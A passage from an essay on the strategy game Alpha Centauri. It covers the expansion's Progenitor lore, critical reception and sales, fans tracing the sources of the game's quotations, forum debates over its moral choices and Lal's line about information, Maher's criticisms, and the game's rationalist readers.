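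Her satisfaction with the bargain is weak evidence that it was a good one, just as Lal's satisfaction with his implant would be. If she has lost the part of herself that would have missed music or grief, she will not miss them. Unlike Yang's genejacks, she may have agreed beforehand. That matters a good deal, but it does not show that she can judge the operation afterward.

She makes a better argument in the quotation for Sentient Resonance, a technology that StrategyWiki lists as following from Centauri Psi. She suggests that other kinds of minds might scoff at the idea of thinking meat. The phrase recalls Terry Bisson's very short story "They're Made Out of Meat", published in *Omni* in 1991, in which one alien tries to convince another that humans can think even though they are made of flesh. According to the hypertext novel *Figurski at Findhorn on Acid*, copies without Bisson's name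 circulated widely by email and on the Web in the 1990s. The writers at Firaxis could easily have seen one, but the resemblance does not prove that they did.

The argument is that thinking meat would seem absurd to a silicon mind, just as thinking silicon seems absurd to some people. The silicon mind would be wrong, so a feeling of absurdity is poor evidence about what can think. This removes one bad reason to doubt that machines think, but it doesn't show that any do, and skeptics may still have good reasons for doubt.

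Voice already makes the mistake in the original game. It looks for minds like its own and misses the human ones, pruning settlements because their nodes do not think together. The colonists are also slow to see a mind in the fungus. At the first evidence, the leader says, half seriously, "You're telling me this stuff thinks".

### The Progenitors and the Flowering

The expansion also changes what Planet is. A version of the original game's story file has scenes that hint at earlier visitors. At the Borehole Cluster, a set of ancient shafts that reach the magma, an engineer finds metals that do not come from Planet. At the Manifold Nexus, a building with grooved walls that shape sound, the colonists trace some signals to the fungus and others to outer space. In *Alien Crossfire*, the builders' species returns in two groups that are already at war with each other.

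The Progenitors, an alien species, engineered Planet's neural network as one of their experiments with vast living minds. An earlier experiment at Tau Ceti ended in a disaster they call the Flowering, which wiped out most complex animal life in several neighboring star systems. The Progenitors had therefore made the cycle that the colonists thought was natural, and already had reason to fear it. This origin also makes the Planetmind a kind of artificial mind, although it is alive and made of fungus.

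The Progenitors disagree about what to do next. The Manifold Caretakers want no more experiments, and Apolyton lists their agenda as "Prevent Transcendence". The Manifold Usurpers want to bring about a Flowering that they control. According to the expansion's notes, the Usurpers have a one-point penalty in harmony with Planet "due to their intent to subvert the Transcendence process".

The Caretakers' position makes the human plan look reckless, because the colonists' scientist had only his own theory and Planet's agreement, and knew nothing of Tau Ceti. But the Caretakers are not neutral, since they would also prevent the Ascent that could free Planet from its cycle. Either alien faction can win by building six Subspace Generators. In the epilogue for that victory, green beams rise from every direction and meet high above Planet. The human leaders at last consider working together, but the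 epilogue ends with the words "Too late."

Firaxis Games wrote a separate epilogue for a Usurper who merges with the Planetmind and becomes its dominant personality. The defeated human leader wanders through a mind that the alien has marked everywhere, among other trapped human souls. The text describes the loser's fate as "an eternity living in someone else's dream". In the original epilogue, Voice notices that the losing leader is unhappy and offers a way out, but in this one the leader escapes without help, by hiding in the mind of an alien colonist on a ship bound for Earth.

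## How readers took up the game, 1999 to 2026

### Reviews and sales

Critics liked the game from the start. *PC Gamer* gave it 98 percent, one point more than *Civilization II*, and no game had beaten that score by 2019. Denny Atkin of GameSpot called the factions its "most impressive aspect". J.C. Herz of *The New York Times* suggested that it combined *SimCity* and Herbert's *Dune*. But Game Revolution gave it a B+ because so much of it resembled *Civilization II*. In 2006, the magazine *Edge* complained that the player could have no "rational discourse" with the other leaders.

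*Alpha Centauri* sold modestly for a game in the *Civilization* family. Americans bought 224,939 copies by the end of 1999 and 281,115 by September 2000, while *Civilization II* eventually sold 3 million worldwide. Some of the people involved have claimed sales of up to 1 million for *Alpha Centauri*. The Digital Antiquarian suspects this is a little inflated but still puts the total in the high hundreds of thousands.

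The figures are compatible, because the American count stops after nineteen months and leaves out every other country. To reach a million, the game would have needed about 719,000 more sales, abroad or after that period. That is possible, since Electronic Arts bundled the game with its expansion in 2000 and GOG.com still sells it as a download, but it is a large number to accept without evidence.

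### Players look up the quotations

Within four months of the release, players were checking the quotations against books they owned. Guynemer (1999), in *Inspiration for quotes*, a thread on an *Alpha Centauri* forum, reported finding the source of a line that had always seemed haunting. In the quotation for the Singularity Inductor, Zakharov says decent people shouldn't think too much about what happens behind an event horizon. Stephen Hawking writes in *A Brief History of Time* that singularities occur only in places like black holes, where an event horizon keeps them "decently hidden from outside view". This is a good match because both passages use a form of the word "decent", which is rare in discussions of black holes.

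Another player matched the quotation for the Command Nexus, a secret project, to Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*. Someone else was sure that Morgan's "human behavior is economic behavior" was nearly pure Marx and promised to produce the original but never did. The game credits some of its borrowings, such as Einstein's remark about God playing dice, but Guynemer's match is based only on resemblance.

A player called MichaeltheGreat objected to the physics in one quotation, in which Zakharov claims that there are quarks behind electrons. Electrons have no known parts, and quarks make up protons and neutrons. MichaeltheGreat then confused two families of particles, and admitted the mistake when someone else pointed it out. Within a week, the discussion had moved on to the age of the universe.

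### Fan fiction, a successor and a close reading

Some fans brought the game's writing into other games. A reader of the 2009 blog post *Alpha Centauri Revisited* explained how to copy the game's original recordings into *Planetfall*, a fan-made remake that runs inside *Civilization IV*, so the leaders would speak there too.

Others wrote their own stories. In *Alpha Centauri* (2010), an essay on his website, the game designer Adrian Hon confessed to writing a "horribly derivative space opera" set in the game's world. He thought the leaders' strong personalities made settling Planet more exciting than replaying 6,000 years of known history, even for players who had no idea what Photon/Wave Mechanics was. He liked the way the game mixed hard science with politics and ideas such as the technological singularity, though he did not think it broke new ground in its subject.

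Hon also explained that there was no sequel because Electronic Arts held the rights to *Alpha Centauri*, while a rival publisher, Take-Two, owned Firaxis. In October 2014, Firaxis instead released *Civilization: Beyond Earth*, a new game about colonizing an alien world, which many fans found weaker. One fan on the Penny Arcade forums called it a "fiasco" and began recruiting players for a multiplayer game of the original. In *Ready for some SMAC talk* (2017), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, several people called *Beyond Earth* bland, and one had bought it and forgotten it existed.

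They had gathered to discuss a blog, *Paean to SMAC*, which goes through the game one quotation at a time and takes its name from the fans' abbreviation of the title. Its opening post, *Introduction (to SMAC)*, which the blogger Dan Q reposted in 2017, is about the game's first film. For about twenty seconds, the player sees little but stars while a woman reads the passage from Genesis in which God drives Adam out of Eden. She gives her source as "The Conclave Bible, Datalinks". The post points out that a Bible quotation would normally come with chapter and verse, and raises the questions of what the Datalinks are and which edition this is. The player meets this puzzle about the future before taking a turn.

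The thread's sharpest disagreement was about the University. The blog had attributed the faction's extra drones to unethical experiments, and had suggested that such experiments might help the social sciences catch up with the physical ones. A reader called Panjandrum replied that the Nazi experiments the blog alluded to were medical, sadistic and scientifically worthless, and that the real difficulty for social scientists is that human life has too many variables to control. Another reader suggested that each faction's weakness is a blind spot rather than a consequence of its strength. The rules fit either reading, since they list the research bonus and the drones as separate traits. A third reader thought a society made up entirely of academics would be unhappy even without the experiments.

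MetaFilter users discussed the game again in August 2019, for its twentieth anniversary, in *Beware of he who would deny you access to information* (2019). Much of the thread was about the cruel options in the rules, such as "nerve stapling", which pacifies rioting drones, and planet busters, which kill on an enormous scale. One reader asked whether it was right to use them and reported that "The answer was always yes", but was glad to have had the chance to think about it. Another usually played the Peacekeepers, partly because they were reluctant to do such things even in a game. A third remembered realizing afterward "how vile a tyrant I was" for trying to build a utopia by force. These are only a handful of fans, but some of them clearly took the moral questions seriously.

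### Lal's warning about information

The 2019 thread took its title from Commissioner Lal, who warns against anyone who would deny you access to information, because that person secretly "dreams himself your master". People like the line because they can understand it without knowing the game and use it in arguments about censorship. In a 2025 online discussion of Maher's history, one reader called it a favorite and admitted to reciting it in public as if a real person had said it.

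In the full passage, from the *U.N. Declaration of Rights*, Lal claims that the Americans learned in Earth's final century that only the free flow of information protects people from tyranny. He says that people whose rulers lose their grip on information will soon "burst with freedom and vitality", while a free nation that gradually restricts public debate has already begun a "rapid slide into despotism". Lal is more interested in whether a country is gaining or losing freedom than in how free it is today, so even a small restriction in a free country worries him.

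"Only" is too strong, because courts and elections also restrain rulers, though both work badly when nobody can find out what the rulers are doing. The warning about motives is weaker still, because people withhold information for many reasons. Lal is a surgeon, and he presumably kept his patients' records private.

Another participant in the 2025 discussion found the passage ironic, saying that the free flow of information had made journalism nearly worthless and spread misinformation. Someone replied that burying the truth in nonsense is also a way of controlling information. On that view, Lal's point still holds when someone buries the truth on purpose, but people also spread falsehoods because they believe or enjoy them. Lal does not consider a country where everyone can speak but few people know what to believe.

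### Maher's objections and the replies

The Digital Antiquarian calls the fiction "thoughtful and bold, even disturbing" but finds that it conflicts with how the game plays. Maher objects that a game supposed to be about big ideas makes the player spend most of the time on fiddly chores, and he gets discouraged once he has a dozen bases and 50 or 60 units to manage. Automatic governors are meant to help, but a governor "will happily continue researching string theory" while the citizens riot. Some admirers partly agree. *In Praise Of*, a blog post, calls it the best game of its kind for science fiction fans, but says that this isn't particularly because of how it plays.

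Maher also thinks that players can fully appreciate the story and quotations only once, and that afterward they mostly click past them to build the next thing. Several fans are exceptions. One member of the 2017 thread sometimes plays on an easy setting just to collect all the secret projects and rewatch their films. A commenter on Maher's article played as a child, mostly as the Believers because they had the coolest cities, and didn't notice that the game touched on interesting philosophical points until returning to it as an adult. But people who comment on a game after 26 years are unusually fond of it, and Maher may well be right about everyone else.

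Another commenter, CJ, gave a better defense of how the two halves fit together. CJ argued that players of a 4X game usually see a project as a number, such as an extra point of police, and that *Alpha Centauri* keeps reminding them what the number would mean for the people affected. CJ admitted that this never got in the way of building the projects. The reminder may depend on the chores Maher dislikes, because players who are busy adjusting numbers are the ones who need it.

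Maher thinks little of *Alien Crossfire*. He suspects Firaxis made it more from obligation than passion, and he finds the two alien factions out of place. One commenter first played it about twenty years after its release and dislikes several things about it, but now plays it more often than the original because it is less familiar. A poster in the 2017 thread said it was not good. None of them mentions the cyborgs' leader, whose line about thinking meat is among the better arguments in either game.

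Maher's most interesting criticism is that the game is "disarmingly good at mirroring the beliefs of its players back at them". Part of his evidence is that many players find an environmentalist message in it, although Reynolds stated a different message in the manual.

Another example comes from his own comment section, where a reader called Ishkur argued that the secret projects become steadily more sinister, and that by the end "you find yourself agreeing with the Religious faction". Ishkur took the game as a warning to people today about surveillance and the control of behavior. Other players drew nearly the opposite lesson.

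### Transhumanist and rationalist readers

In a comment on LessWrong, the forum at the center of the rationalist community, one player recalled staying up two nights in a row to play the game soon after its release. The player wondered whether it was "loaded" with ideas that made LessWrong's thinking easier to accept more than a decade later, so the comment dates from 2009 or after. As examples, the player quoted the two passages in which Chairman Yang defends altering the human body.

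The commenter says that many of the same ideas appear throughout science fiction, and that what seemed distinctive about the game was an attitude, a habit of comparing values and asking how a person chooses them. The factions encourage this, because nearly every one of them could lead to a utopia or a dystopia. This account is plausible and fits Reynolds's wish to have players test their visions of the future against rival ones. But it is one person's guess about their own childhood, and a young person who would lose two nights' sleep over this game might have liked LessWrong anyway.

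Another LessWrong post shared *The school of science fiction*, an essay by a blogger named Federico with a broader version of the same idea. Federico had failed to persuade his friends that friendly AI is an important problem, and one of his two explanations is that they did not get enough science fiction at a formative age. His examples include stories by Philip K. Dick, including one about automated factories that keep running after the war they were built for. If he is right, *Alpha Centauri* could have been one influence among many, and a reader who never played it could have picked up the same ideas from novels.

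People outside the rationalist community also have strong memories of the game. The personal essay *A game I have loved and what it taught me* (2017) describes a teenager who expected only entertainment and as an adult remembers the game as "a wellspring of ideas". In *Nerdiness from Noah* (2013), Kristula-Green began a Daily Beast column on the politics of games, with Alpha Centauri as its first subject.

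There is some evidence of a rationalist following, but it is limited and comes from ordinary readers. It does not connect the game to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, or to other prominent writers such as Scott Alexander, Gwern Branwen and Zvi Mowshowitz. There is even less evidence of a transhumanist following. Players mention the game's transhumanist themes, but they may enjoy those themes without being transhumanists. The evidence here does not link the game to Anders Sandberg, a well-known transhumanist researcher, or to the Extropians mailing list, where many transhumanists were talking when the game came out.

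The game also does not appear to have played much of a role in the AI debates of 2025 and 2026, though some fans have had chatbots imitate its characters. In the 2025 discussion of Maher's article, one fan described spending several days having ChatGPT answer in the style of different faction leaders, and said that many of the longest answers came from its Zakharov. Someone also had Grok, another chatbot, write new quotations. Grok's Zakharov locates the soul of the machine "in the dance of electrons", which matches the character's solemn tone but makes no argument, whereas the original at least gave a recipe for consciousness that a reader could test and find inadequate.
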